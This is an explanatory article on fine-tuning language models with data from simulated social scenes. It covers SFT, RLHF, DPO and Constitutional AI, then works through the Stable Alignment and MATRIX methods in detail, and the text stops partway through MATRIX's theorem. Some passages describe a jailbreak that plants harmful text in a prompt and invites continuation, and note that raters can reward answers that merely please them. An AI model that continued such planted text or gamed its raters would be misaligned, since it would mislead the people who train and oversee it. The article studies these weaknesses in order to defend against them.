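# Fine-tuning language models on interaction data from simulated social scenes

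## What does it mean to train a model on simulated social scenes?

Training on simulated social scenes is a family of methods for fine-tuning large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Several agents (language models prompted to play participants) discuss a question, react to a proposed answer or negotiate over a task. Some of them rate or criticise what the others wrote. Developers turn the transcript, ratings and rewritten answers into training data. The usual aim is alignment, which means getting a model to behave in line with human intentions and values. Most of these methods date from 2024 and 2025, and nearly all their parts come from older training methods.

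### The ordinary training methods

A language model is first pretrained to continue text from a very large corpus, which does not yet make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. All training after pretraining is called post-training. A *starting model* is the model before a given round of post-training, whether or not it has already had some alignment training.

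*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The same question can serve to compare the methods.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to reproduce example answers. For the wifi question, a contractor might write a short refusal that mentions privacy and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. Training then makes each word of that refusal more probable, given the question and the words before it. The example gives the model one good answer but no information about which other answers would be worse, or by how much.

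**Preference training** supplies that comparison. The model writes two answers to the wifi question, one recommending a hacking app and one declining, and a person marks the second as better. In the version with a reward model, known as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), many such judgments go into training a second model that gives any answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that the judge prefers one answer to the other:

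$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The language model then practises on new questions, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

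where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model would wander off to answers unlike any the reward model has seen, where the scores mean little, and it could collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

The template for this pipeline is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and trained a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.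 Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly. Training with simulated labellers raises the same question of whose judgments the model learns.

Preference training also works without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution for any reward function:

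$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the question alone, it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from the score of another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing but that difference. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

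$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). In the wifi case, each update raises the probability of the refusal relative to the starting model and lowers that of the app recommendation. The update is largest when the model currently ranks the app recommendation above the refusal.

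**AI feedback**, or RLAIF, uses the same process but replaces the human judge with a language model. The model reads the wifi question with two answers marked A and B and picks the better one. The attraction is price, since by Lambert's 2026 figures one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more and one from a capable model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. A model judge tends to repeat the same mistake, rather than make scattered ones as human labellers do, so the trained model picks it up as a pattern. For example, it is well documented that models used as judges favour their own answers over those of other models.

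**Constitutional AI**, the method for which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic coined the term RLAIF, gives the AI judge written principles and adds a stage in which the model corrects its own answers. Their starting model had been trained only to be helpful, so its draft answer to the wifi question recommended an app. They then prompted the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and it replied that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law. Finally, they prompted it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble. The critique and rewrite can be repeated several times, each time with a randomly chosen principle. The stage ends with SFT on the final rewrites. Next, the model produces pairs of answers to harmful prompts, a language model chooses between them using one of the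 principles, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

The constitution had about ten principles, whereas RLHF normally needed tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness and relied on the AI only for harmlessness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. That was in 2022, and according to Lambert, Anthropic still uses the method for its Claude models, with an updated constitution.

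### From a critic to a scene

In Constitutional AI, a model drafts a response, criticises it using a written principle, and revises it. Methods based on simulated scenes replace the written principle with a cast of characters. Details vary a good deal, but the general procedure is as follows.

1. *Pose a question or a task.* It may be a user's question, such as the one about the wifi, or a social task, for instance a character who wants to talk a reluctant friend into joining a trip.
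2. *Let agents interact.* Each agent receives a persona, meaning a description of the person or role to play, and often a memory of what it has said and seen. In a scene for the wifi question one agent could follow the bad advice, and another could play the neighbour who discovers a stranger on the network.
3. *Collect what comes out.* This can be a number on a scale, a written objection, the neighbour's reaction, or a new version of the answer that takes these into account.
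4. *Turn the record into training examples.* The question with its final revision makes an SFT example. The draft and the revision side by side make a preference pair for DPO. Ratings can serve as rewards.
5. *Train.* Afterwards the model answers directly, with no simulation running.

Simulating a scene before every reply is slow, so developers run the scenes once, in advance, and train the model to immediately give the kind of answer the scenes led to. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, or on its own outputs made with extra computation.

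*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) surveys alignment methods that need little human labelling and sorts them by where the training signal comes from. It places social interaction under "environment feedback", along with public opinion and external tools, and defines that category as feedback from an existing environment rather than a trained model. The label is awkward for simulated scenes because their environment consists of text that trained models wrote.

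### Four choices that tell the methods apart

Methods differ in which model plays the roles. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents Stable Alignment, in which larger OpenAI models of the time play a society of a hundred agents and a small model learns from the record. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents MATRIX, in which the model being trained plays every role itself. When a stronger model plays the roles, some of the improvement may come from copying that model, and a fair test has to separate this from the effect of the scene.

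A simulated judge is an agent or a prompted model whose ratings or reactions become a training signal. It may be a character in the scene or stand outside it. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains models on conversations between characters with private goals and uses GPT-4 to score each finished conversation. *RLHS* (2025) keeps the evaluators of ordinary preference training but shows them a simulated outcome before they judge, so advice that sounded good at the time can be rated lower if a shopper later regrets following it.

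The judge may score how well an answer fits social values, how much it harms the people it affects, or whether a character got what it wanted. These scores can differ. For example, a score for reaching the goal alone does not distinguish a negotiator who persuades honestly from one who uses pressure. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) therefore adds up rewards on several dimensions, including how well the speaker maintains the relationship. The criterion can also cover longer-term effects. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model project chains of events that could follow from a piece of advice and ask how particular groups would fare.

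Methods differ in which part of the record the model trains on. Some use only the final revision, while others also use the rejected drafts, the written criticism, or every turn of a successful conversation. *Sotopia-RL* gives each utterance its own reward, because one tactful remark can rescue an otherwise poor conversation and a single score for the whole conversation would not show which remark it was.

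| Method | Who plays the roles | Who judges | Criterion | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Alignment, by Liu and colleagues | Larger models; the starting model stays out | Neighbouring agents and separate observers | Fit with social values; engagement | Rated answers, written feedback and revisions |
| MATRIX, by Pang and colleagues | The starting model, in every role | The same model | Harm to the people in the scene | Revised answers and dialogue from the scenes |
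| SOTOPIA-π, by Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, or two copies of the starting model | GPT-4 | Whether the character reached its goal | Turns from highly rated conversations |
| Long-horizon simulation, by Sun and colleagues | An event-predicting model, which can be the starting model | The same model, describing the concerns of affected groups | Risk to those groups over time | Revised answers, as the preferred half of DPO pairs |
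| *RLHS* | A model that simulates the user's decision and its outcome | Evaluators who see that outcome | How good the answer looks in hindsight | Preference judgments |

### The motive, and two doubts

Proponents base their case on how people learn. Liu and colleagues point out that humans pick up norms by acting, hearing what others think and adjusting, whereas language models train "in social isolation" on a fixed body of text. They think this produces models that recite stock refusals and fail when a situation is unfamiliar or a user tries to trick them. Wang and colleagues also appeal to research on social learning, and Pang and colleagues to the sociological idea that values take shape when people weigh the concerns of everyone involved. A recent survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), finds that RLHF and DPO make models more helpful and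 less harmful but struggle when people's preferences conflict or change over time. It describes a field that increasingly treats alignment as an interactive process rather than a single transfer of preferences.

The analogy with human learning is limited, though, because the critics in a simulated scene are often copies of one model, or a few models trained on much the same text. A child's critics are other people, who have their own interests and know things the child does not.

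It is therefore doubtful whether simulated judges add any values. Pang and colleagues write that MATRIX activates knowledge of social norms that the model already has and creates no new knowledge. That can still be very useful. A model may answer, when asked, that hacking a neighbour's wifi is wrong, and still recommend an app for doing it. Simulating a scene that includes the neighbour could close that gap. But simulation seems much less likely to supply the outlook of a community that the model represents badly, and Liu and colleagues warn that simulations with publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream judgments.

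The other doubt is about repeating the process. A model trained on one set of scenes can play the roles in the next, with a judge again choosing which answers to keep. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to some moral question take a minority view, and the judge, given two drafts, keeps the majority view whenever it appears. The minority view then survives only when both drafts express it, which happens 9% of the time. If the retrained model reproduces that share and the cycle runs again, the figure drops below 1%. No real judge is so consistent, but even a mild preference for the majority view reduces the minority share. The danger is value narrowing, a loss of variety in the value judgments that a model expresses or can represent. Liu and colleagues kept their starting model out of the simulated society to avoid a related problem, model collapse, in which models can deteriorate when they train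 on their own output.

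## How do agents that rate and revise one another produce training data?

Stable Alignment (2023) is the oldest method in the table above. Liu and colleagues keep nearly everything the agents write: first answers, criticism, ratings and rewritten answers. The models are long out of date, but the paper is still useful for seeing how a discussion becomes training data because it includes most of the prompts and the full training formula.

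### The Sandbox

Liu and colleagues call their simulated society the Sandbox, a ten-by-ten grid with one agent in each cell. They built three of these societies, each running on a single OpenAI model: text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or GPT-4. They took 9,662 controversial or risky questions as topics from a dataset Anthropic had released for training assistants to be helpful and harmless.

All hundred agents in a society therefore share one model. They have no personas. The prompt for a first answer identifies each agent only by a number from 1 to 100, without an age, occupation or political outlook. Apart from their numbers, the agents differ only in their neighbours and memories.

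One part of the agent's memory stores every question it has been asked, with the answer it gave, and the other stores the comments and scores its answers received. When a new question arrives, the program turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to find the most similar past question. If the match is close enough, the program adds the old question and answer to the prompt, so the agent can refer to its earlier position when it answers the new question.

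The model behind the agents is not trained while the simulation runs, so an agent can improve only because better answers accumulate in its memory and shape its later drafts. Liu and colleagues write that the society could not make progress without this memory.

In this setup, progress means obeying what Liu and colleagues call the Sandbox Rule. Their July 2023 preprint worded it as an instruction to improve the impression one leaves on others "by better aligning your responses with social values". The prompts they later published for drafts and ratings do not contain this rule, so it presumably applies when an agent revises.

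A second kind of agent, the observer, only rates answers. Observers run on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and have no memory. Liu and colleagues describe them as objective judges, but they are objective only in that their earlier ratings can't affect later ones. They still have any leanings their model has.

### One question, from draft to revision

The agents follow a procedure called Back-Scatter. One question Liu and colleagues use to explain it comes from someone who wants to steal money from a cash register without getting caught. The following walk-through uses their steps, but the answers and scores are invented.

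1. *Draft.* The question goes to agent 45, which finds nothing similar in its memory. Its draft suggests taking sums too small for anyone to miss.
2. *Peer feedback.* The program selects other agents, either nearby on the grid or further away, and drops some of them at random, on the reasoning that people consult a few acquaintances and not everyone in reach. Each selected agent reads the question and the draft, gives a rating from 1 to 7 and writes down its reason. One of them gives a 2 and objects that the answer assists a theft for which a colleague may get the blame.
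3. *Revision.* The program combines the comments and returns them to agent 45, which rewrites its answer in the hope of better feedback next time. The new version declines to help, points out that the act is a crime and suggests asking the employer for an advance on wages.
4. *Storage.* The revised answer enters agent 45's memory. If a question about shoplifting comes up later, the agent will see this answer before it writes a draft.
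5. *Observer ratings.* Observers score the answer before and after the revision, say 2 and 6. These are the scores that later steer the training.

The name Stable Alignment refers to the fourth step. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer in memory reflects a group's consensus rather than one agent's opinion, so the procedure is built to produce agreement. The written comments record a peer's dissent, but agent 45 has to produce one answer and has a strong incentive to choose one that nobody will object to.

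The peers in this scene read an answer and judge whether it sounds right. No agent plays the shop owner or the colleague, acts on the advice, or faces the consequences. The exchange ends after one revision, without a reply from the person who asked. Liu and colleagues consider this a shortcoming because a model trained on single questions and answers may learn to refuse anything that looks dangerous, whereas in a conversation it could first find out what the person wants.

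### What counts as a social value

Liu and colleagues hope that discussion of controversial topics will let social norms emerge among the agents. Their rating prompt leaves limited room for that. It asks how well the answer is "aligned with shared social values" and then explains what such an answer should be:

- harmless, meaning not toxic and unlikely to damage society;
- unbiased with regard to gender, race, ideology and the like;
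- honest and helpful, meaning free of false information, with a step-by-step explanation.

These are close to the criteria that AI companies were already using for their assistants. Anthropic, whose dataset supplied the questions, had described a well-behaved model as "helpful, honest and harmless". The prompt gives each peer this list every time it rates an answer, so the agents did not develop the criteria by talking to one another. In this respect the prompt works like a very short constitution, and the method is closer to Constitutional AI than its description as a society suggests.

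The words "for example" introduce the list of criteria, so a rater may consider others. The criteria also need interpreting, and they can conflict. On the cash-register question, a step-by-step explanation would be helpful but harmful. Raters must give a single number, and the prompt doesn't rank the criteria, so the weight each one gets depends on the model behind the peers. Much of the value judgment in the data lies in this weighting, which comes from OpenAI's earlier training of its models as much as from anything in the Sandbox.

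Liu and colleagues later asked people to compare the trained model with others on the same three criteria. The human evaluation therefore tests whether the model met this definition of social alignment, but not whether people would have chosen that definition themselves.

A second prompt has the rater score engagement, again from 1 to 7, based on how much it "would love to continue talking to" the agent. Engagement is separate from alignment. For example, a stock refusal may be harmless but still end the conversation.

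### How the ratings moved

Before using the data for training, Liu and colleagues tracked the ratings inside the simulation. They ran societies on models of several sizes, with and without earlier alignment training, and plotted the average alignment rating against the average engagement rating as interactions accumulated. They stopped each run when the product of the two averages no longer improved. They call this point Pareto optimality, an economics term for a state in which nothing can get better without something else getting worse. But a run can stop improving without reaching that state, perhaps because these agents can do no better with this kind of feedback.

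Larger models generally ended with better ratings, but going from a GPT-3 model with 6.8 billion parameters to one with 175 billion brought no significant improvement. Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not guarantee alignment and that small models can do reasonably well. In the July preprint, they added that the gains from scale seemed to level off beyond a certain size. That observation concerns GPT-3 and can't be assumed to hold for current models.

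Earlier alignment training made a clearer difference. Aligned models reached a higher final point in fewer interactions, though they varied slightly in whether they favoured alignment or engagement. Liu and colleagues see this as the main practical benefit of alignment training. An unaligned model may reach an acceptable answer after several rounds of criticism, but users expect one immediately, without having to coach the model.

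All these curves depend on ratings from one OpenAI model, which played the observers and had gone through alignment training. The societies ran on other OpenAI models. Some of the aligned societies' advantage could come from a shared style, such as polite refusals with a word of advice, which an observer with similar training would tend to rate highly. The ratings inside the simulation cannot separate the effect of style from that of better judgment.

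### Three kinds of training example

The record of each exchange yields examples of three types, and the model goes through them in order.

*Imitation* examples pair a question with an answer. They come in small groups that share a question but have answers with different ratings. One group could contain agent 45's suggestion to take small sums, its later refusal, and two answers by other agents. The model learns to write the highest-rated answer and avoid the others.

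*Self-critic* examples give the model a question and an answer, and train it to write the feedback that the answer received. For the first draft, it would learn to write something like the objection that a colleague may get the blame. The examples include both good and bad answers, and the training method is plain SFT.

*Realignment* examples train the model to turn a bad answer into a better one. In the July 2023 version, the model receives the question, a low-rated draft, the peers' comments and a request to revise, and it learns to write the revision. In the published version, the model receives the question and the low-rated draft and must write the feedback as well as the improved answer, which is why the self-critic stage comes first.

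This third type, the realignment example, prepares a model for a common kind of jailbreak (an attempt to trick it into misbehaving), in which the prompt contains harmful text and invites the model to continue in the same spirit. A user might ask about robbing a bank, add that the first step is to disable the alarm, and request the next step. A model that has seen only clean questions with good answers has no practice with this. Realignment examples put the misbehaviour in the prompt and follow it with a correction, so the model learns to change course after a bad start. In tests by Liu and colleagues, leaving out this stage hurt performance most on prompts of this kind.

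An ordinary preference dataset would record only that the refusal is better than the suggestion to take small sums. It would leave out the reason, the size of the difference and the fact that one answer is a correction of the other.

### The contrastive loss

For the imitation and realignment stages, Liu and colleagues devised a training objective called contrastive preference optimization. It builds on the ordinary SFT loss, which is higher when the model assigns an answer a lower probability. An average loss of 2.0 per token (a word or piece of a word) corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% per token, and a loss of 2.3 to about 10%. Training lowers the loss of text that the model should write.

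Within a group of answers to one question, let $J_{\text{best}}$ be the loss of the answer with the highest rating $r_{\text{best}}$, and let $J_i$ and $r_i$ be the loss and rating of any other answer. The objective is

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\big\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)\,M,\; 0\big\}$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the best answer. The sum adds a penalty for every other answer to which the model still assigns too high a probability. The lower an answer's rating, the less probable it should be, and its loss must exceed that of the best answer by the rating gap times a constant $M$. Once it does, the expression in the brackets turns negative, the maximum replaces it with zero, and the answer adds no penalty. The weight $\lambda$ scales the penalties.

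Suppose the group for the cash-register question has three answers, with $M = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Answer | Rating | Current loss | Loss it should have | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 45's revision | 6 | 2.0 | as low as possible | none |
| Agent 45's first draft | 2 | 2.3 | at least 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Another agent's answer | 5 | 2.2 | at least 2.1 | 0 |

The first draft is four points worse than the revision, so its loss should be at least 0.4 higher. It is only 0.3 higher, and the shortfall of 0.1 becomes a penalty. The other agent's answer is one point worse and needs a distance of 0.1. It already has 0.2, so the model can leave it alone. The total is

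$$2.0 + 0.2 \times (0.1 + 0) = 2.02$$

Although small, the penalty changes the direction of the update by adding a push of strength 0.2 against the first draft. It also makes the push towards the revision 1.2 times as strong. Without the penalty, the model would only learn to write the revision.

Liu and colleagues also printed pseudocode for the method, but it computes something different from the published formula. The formula replaces each negative value with zero and then adds up the results. The pseudocode first averages all the values, including the negative ones, and replaces the average with zero only if it is negative. In the example, the values 0.1 and −0.1 average to zero, so the penalty vanishes and the total is exactly 2.0. The model then does not unlearn the first draft at all, because the surplus distance of a fairly good answer has cancelled the shortfall of a bad one. The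 formula in the July preprint also sets negative values to zero, but it divides the sum by the number of lower-rated answers, which would give 2.01.

How much this matters depends on $M$, and the paper does not state its value. The project's own instructions, reproduced on the *Stable Alignment* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, include a sample training command that sets the margin to 10. If the code applies that number as the pseudocode does, a difference of one rating point would require a loss that is higher by 10, or a typical token probability about 22,000 times lower. Hardly any fluent answer would meet that requirement, so every penalty would stay active, and the formula and pseudocode would differ only by a constant factor. The command also passes the length of the rating scale to the program, so the code may shrink the ratings first. Dividing them by seven would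 still require a gap in loss of 1.4 per rating point.

The size of the margin also affects whether the penalty fades as the model improves, as Liu and colleagues expect, leaving little more than SFT on the best answers. This is plausible with $M = 0.1$, but with a margin that answers can hardly ever satisfy, training would keep pushing the model away from bad answers for as long as it lasted. Liu and colleagues found that pushing too hard, through a large $\lambda$ or many low-rated answers per group, lowered the alignment ratings and made the model's text less natural, as measured by the probability a larger language model assigned to it. They settled on $\lambda = 0.2$ and three low-rated answers for each best one.

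Unlike DPO, the objective uses how much better one answer is rated than another. DPO treats a pair rated 6 and 5 the same as a pair rated 6 and 2. Using the size of the gap helps only if distances on the observers' scale are meaningful, and a language model that gives a text a 5 might well give it a 6 under a slightly different prompt. The contrastive loss at least limits the damage from near-ties, since a small gap in rating requires only a small gap in loss. Liu and colleagues saw noisier training with RRHF, a method that ranks several answers, and attribute this to its difficulty in ordering answers with similar ratings.

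The objective lacks DPO's comparison with the starting model, so only the SFT term on the best answer keeps the model's text sensible while training makes the other answers less likely.

Training uses the fixed ratings from the finished simulation, so it needs no reward model. Liu and colleagues argue that this protects against reward gaming, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. A model trained on a fixed record cannot search for weaknesses in the observers. However, the agents in the Sandbox revised their answers to get better feedback, so answers that merely please the raters can enter the record before training begins.

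### How much data the Sandbox produced

The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the dataset. The main text gives 169,000 examples, but an appendix gives about 42,000 for the first release and 93,800 for the second. The project's instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, largely resolve this. They list 93,800 examples for the complete first set and 169,000 for the complete second set, so the appendix seems to list the first set's size under the second release.

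The remaining figure, 42,000, is probably the size of a sample. The files that Liu and colleagues released contain imitation, self-critic and realignment examples in a ratio of 5 to 1 to 1. The complete first set had 29,800 imitation examples. If the public file kept all of them and added a fifth as many of each other type, it would contain about 41,700 examples.

The second set breaks down as follows.

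| Type of example | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18,200 | 10,400 | 20,200 | 48,800 |
| Self-critic | 36,300 | 18,300 | 40,000 | 94,600 |
| Realignment | 18,200 | 3,400 | 4,000 | 25,600 |
| Total | 72,700 | 32,100 | 64,200 | 169,000 |

Criticism makes up more than half of the full set but only one-seventh of the public files. A model trained on the full set therefore spends much of its training learning to judge answers, and anyone who repeats the experiment with the public files trains on a considerably different mixture.

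The oldest of the three models, text-davinci-002, supplied 71% of the realignment examples, probably because each example needs a poor draft to start from and better-aligned models write fewer of them. The first set, which used a ChatGPT society instead of a GPT-4 one, partly fits this explanation. ChatGPT contributed only 700 of the 7,000 realignment examples, but text-davinci-003 produced nearly as many as text-davinci-002. If this explanation is right, a society of well-behaved agents is a poor source of the examples that helped most against jailbreaks. Developers may be able to get around this by starting the agents off with bad answers, since the sample command in the instructions for running a simulation selects an initial setting called "all_bad".

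### Why the starting model stays outside

Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's small LLaMA 7B model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples generated by GPT-3. To guard against model collapse, they did not use Alpaca as an agent in the Sandbox.

The exclusion also means that everything the small model learned from the Sandbox was written by larger models. That makes the method a form of distillation, and Liu and colleagues accept the description. They cite earlier findings that small models trained on the output of large ones become safer even when they do not catch up in knowledge or reasoning, possibly because alignment is more a matter of style than of new facts. But they maintain that the interaction adds something to simple copying, and report somewhat weaker results when a single agent supplied the data.

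In a later preprint, *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) also warned that data from the Sandbox may inherit the biases of the larger models behind the agents. OpenAI models act as both peers and observers, so a bias they share would look like consensus. Keeping LLaMA out prevents it from reinforcing its own mistakes but doesn't protect against such a shared bias.

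## How does a model rehearse the reactions of the people its answer affects?

In MATRIX, a method by Pang and colleagues, the starting model simulates a scene in which one character follows its advice and others react, whereas the agents in Stable Alignment judge how an answer sounds without acting on it. The starting model plays every character in the scene, then rewrites its answer based on what happened. Pang and colleagues compare this to a monopolylogue, a stage show in which one performer plays all the characters.

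The experiments mainly used Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, an open model without safety training, in versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The model had no help from a larger model or human labellers, so any improvement had to come from what it had already learned.

### The cast

The model first drafts an answer in the usual way. It then reads the question and the draft and invents up to four roles.

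The *user agent* represents the person who asked. The model splits its draft answer into steps, which become the user agent's actions. *Reactive agents* represent people those actions might affect, each with a name, an age, character traits and a position in life. *Objects*, such as a bank or a calculator, cannot act, but each has a state, described in words, that the agents can notice and change.

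The wording of the prompt influences which people the model includes. Pang and colleagues ask for "frontline grassroots workers, management personnel, key government department staff, and ordinary civilians". These roles suit a question about a bank or a factory. If a parent asks whether to read a teenager's diary, the teenager fits only as an ordinary civilian, and the model may well add an irrelevant official.

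### The modulator

Agents that act freely can do impossible things or contradict each other. They would also all know everything, so nobody could keep a secret or deceive anyone. To prevent this, Pang and colleagues add a *social modulator*, which is the same model with different prompts. It works much like the game master in a role-playing game. After each proposed action, the modulator does the following:

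1. *Feasibility check.* It compares the action with common sense and with its memory of the scene so far, and rejects anything that could not happen.
2. *Objects.* It updates the state of any object that the action changes.
3. *Critique.* It writes down what harm the action could lead to.
4. *Memory.* It stores the action and the critique.
5. *Message distribution.* It decides which agents could notice the action and informs only those.

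The informed agents react, the user agent takes its next step, and the cycle repeats. A scene ends when nobody has anything left to do, or after twelve feasible actions. The modulator can also stop it early if the user agent does something that makes no sense in the scene, which may show that the advice would not work. After the scene ends, the modulator summarises the consequences from its memory, and the model uses this summary to criticise and rewrite the draft.

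The critique prompt has two criteria: whether the event could harm the agent following the advice, and whether it conflicts with "societal values". Harm to a bystander therefore counts only if it conflicts with those values, which the prompt does not define. The prompt is itself a short rule that the modulator applies to every action, although Pang and colleagues contrast MATRIX with methods that depend on predefined human rules. It also covers only harm, not the good the advice might do or what the user would lose if the model refused to help.

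### One request, from draft to critique

Pang and colleagues print one example in detail, for the question "How to steal money from a bank?"

The model's draft describes four methods: armed robbery, card skimming, online fraud and terrorist attacks. The model invents a cast of an aggressive robber with money problems, a bank employee and a police officer. The example lists no objects, though an obvious one would be a vault whose state changes from locked to open. The scene then runs as follows.

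| Action | Critique by the modulator |
|---|---|
| The robber studies the bank's security | Could damage trust in banks and cause financial instability |
| The robber tries to get into the vault, by force or by manipulating employees | Could reduce trust in banks and in the criminal justice system |
| The bank employee tries to talk the robber out of it | Could cause financial loss and distress for customers and staff |
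| The robber takes the money and escapes | The robber could be caught and punished, which conflicts with upholding the law |
| The bank employee is shocked | Same as for the first action |
| The police officer steps up patrols and investigates | Could lead to deaths, injuries and trauma |

The example includes no rejected actions and does not show who was told what. Presumably the feasibility check would stop the robber from walking through the vault door, and message distribution would keep the police officer from learning about the robber's preparations.

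The modulator's summary lists danger to life, trauma, financial loss and damaged trust in banks and the police. The model then receives the question, its draft and these consequences, with a statement that they "will occur" if the user follows the draft. It has to write an updated answer, but the printed example ends before that answer. A reasonable answer would decline, mention the danger to staff and customers, and perhaps suggest where to get help with debts.

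The critiques vary in quality. One lists the arrest of a robber as a conflict with the law, and another links deaths and injuries to a police investigation. The scene also covers little of the draft. The robber only attempts a break-in, but the final summary also condemns skimming and fraud. For a request this blatant, the model could probably have listed the same harms without a scene.

A scene should be more useful when the harm is less obvious, but then it is also harder to know which role to give the user. A crime novelist or a branch manager could ask the same question about bank theft as a robber. If the model casts the user as a robber, the simulation can only show what happens when a robber gets the advice. It can't show what the user wanted, because the model assumed that before the simulation began.

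### Training on the results

Running the scenes in advance saves a lot of time, because twelve actions, with about four prompts each, require around fifty calls to the model. In a test with Mistral 7B, another small open model, Pang and colleagues measured an average of 3.5 seconds per question for the model alone and 342 seconds with MATRIX.

The 6,000 ordinary and 6,000 harmful questions came from the Anthropic dataset that also supplied the questions for Stable Alignment. The training is plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a harmful question, the model learns to write the revised answer directly after the question, without the draft, the scene or the critique. After this training, Mistral took 6 seconds per question, slightly longer than before because its answers were longer.

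The training data also includes dialogues from the scenes, which help the model stay good at simulation. In an ablation (a test that leaves out one component), a model trained without them benefited much less from running MATRIX again. But the dialogues presumably also contain the robber's lines, so the model practises planning a theft as well as refusing to help with one.

After fine-tuning, the model can name affected parties without first simulating a scene. In one printed example, someone asks how to burn a car to destroy evidence. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model warns that this is a serious crime, mentions air pollution and the risk that the fire could spread to other people, and recommends a lawyer. It also partly misreads the question and offers advice on "protecting evidence". GPT-4 declines in a single sentence.

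SFT on question-and-answer pairs rewards the result of the simulation, not the habit of considering others. The model might therefore learn to think about who could get hurt, or it might learn only to give a warning and a list of victims when a question contains certain words.

### The theorem

Pang and colleagues also argue mathematically that MATRIX does better than Constitutional AI. They call an answer aligned if it is harmless and helpful, and one method better than another if, for every question, it is at least as likely to produce an aligned answer.

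In the theorem's model of Constitutional AI, the critique is a fixed text written by people. Its *maximum effectiveness*, $\xi$, is the highest probability, over all questions, that a revision based on it is aligned. MATRIX produces $n$ critiques in a scene. Let $p_i$ be the probability of an aligned revision when the model uses only critique $i$, and $P$ the probability when it uses all of them. The theorem needs three assumptions.

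- **Collective advantage:** all the critiques together work at least as well as any single one, so $P \geq p_i$ for every $i$.
- **Stable critique generation:** there is a number $\lambda$ such that, for any number of critiques, $P \leq e^{\lambda n}\, p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. A small $\lambda$ means that no critique is much worse than the whole set.
- **Alignment chance:** for every question, MATRIX has some chance of producing an aligned answer.

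The theorem states that MATRIX is better than the fixed critique if

$$\sqrt{\xi} < 1 - \sqrt{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that no event in a scene could ever lead to a critique as good as the fixed one. Each $p_i$ is then at most $2\sqrt{\xi} - \xi$ on average, and stable generation gives

$$P \leq \big[e^{\lambda}\,(2\sqrt{\xi} - \xi)\big]^n$$

The condition on $\xi$ makes the bracket smaller than 1, so $P$ shrinks towards zero as the scene gets longer. This contradicts the third assumption, so some events must lead to a good enough critique. If the scene runs long enough, one of these events will happen, and by collective advantage the full set of critiques is at least as good as the critique it leads to.

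Pang and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet because abstract rules give an unaligned model little guidance. They do not estimate $\lambda$, although the result depends heavily on it. The middle column below shows how weak the fixed critique must be for the theorem to apply.

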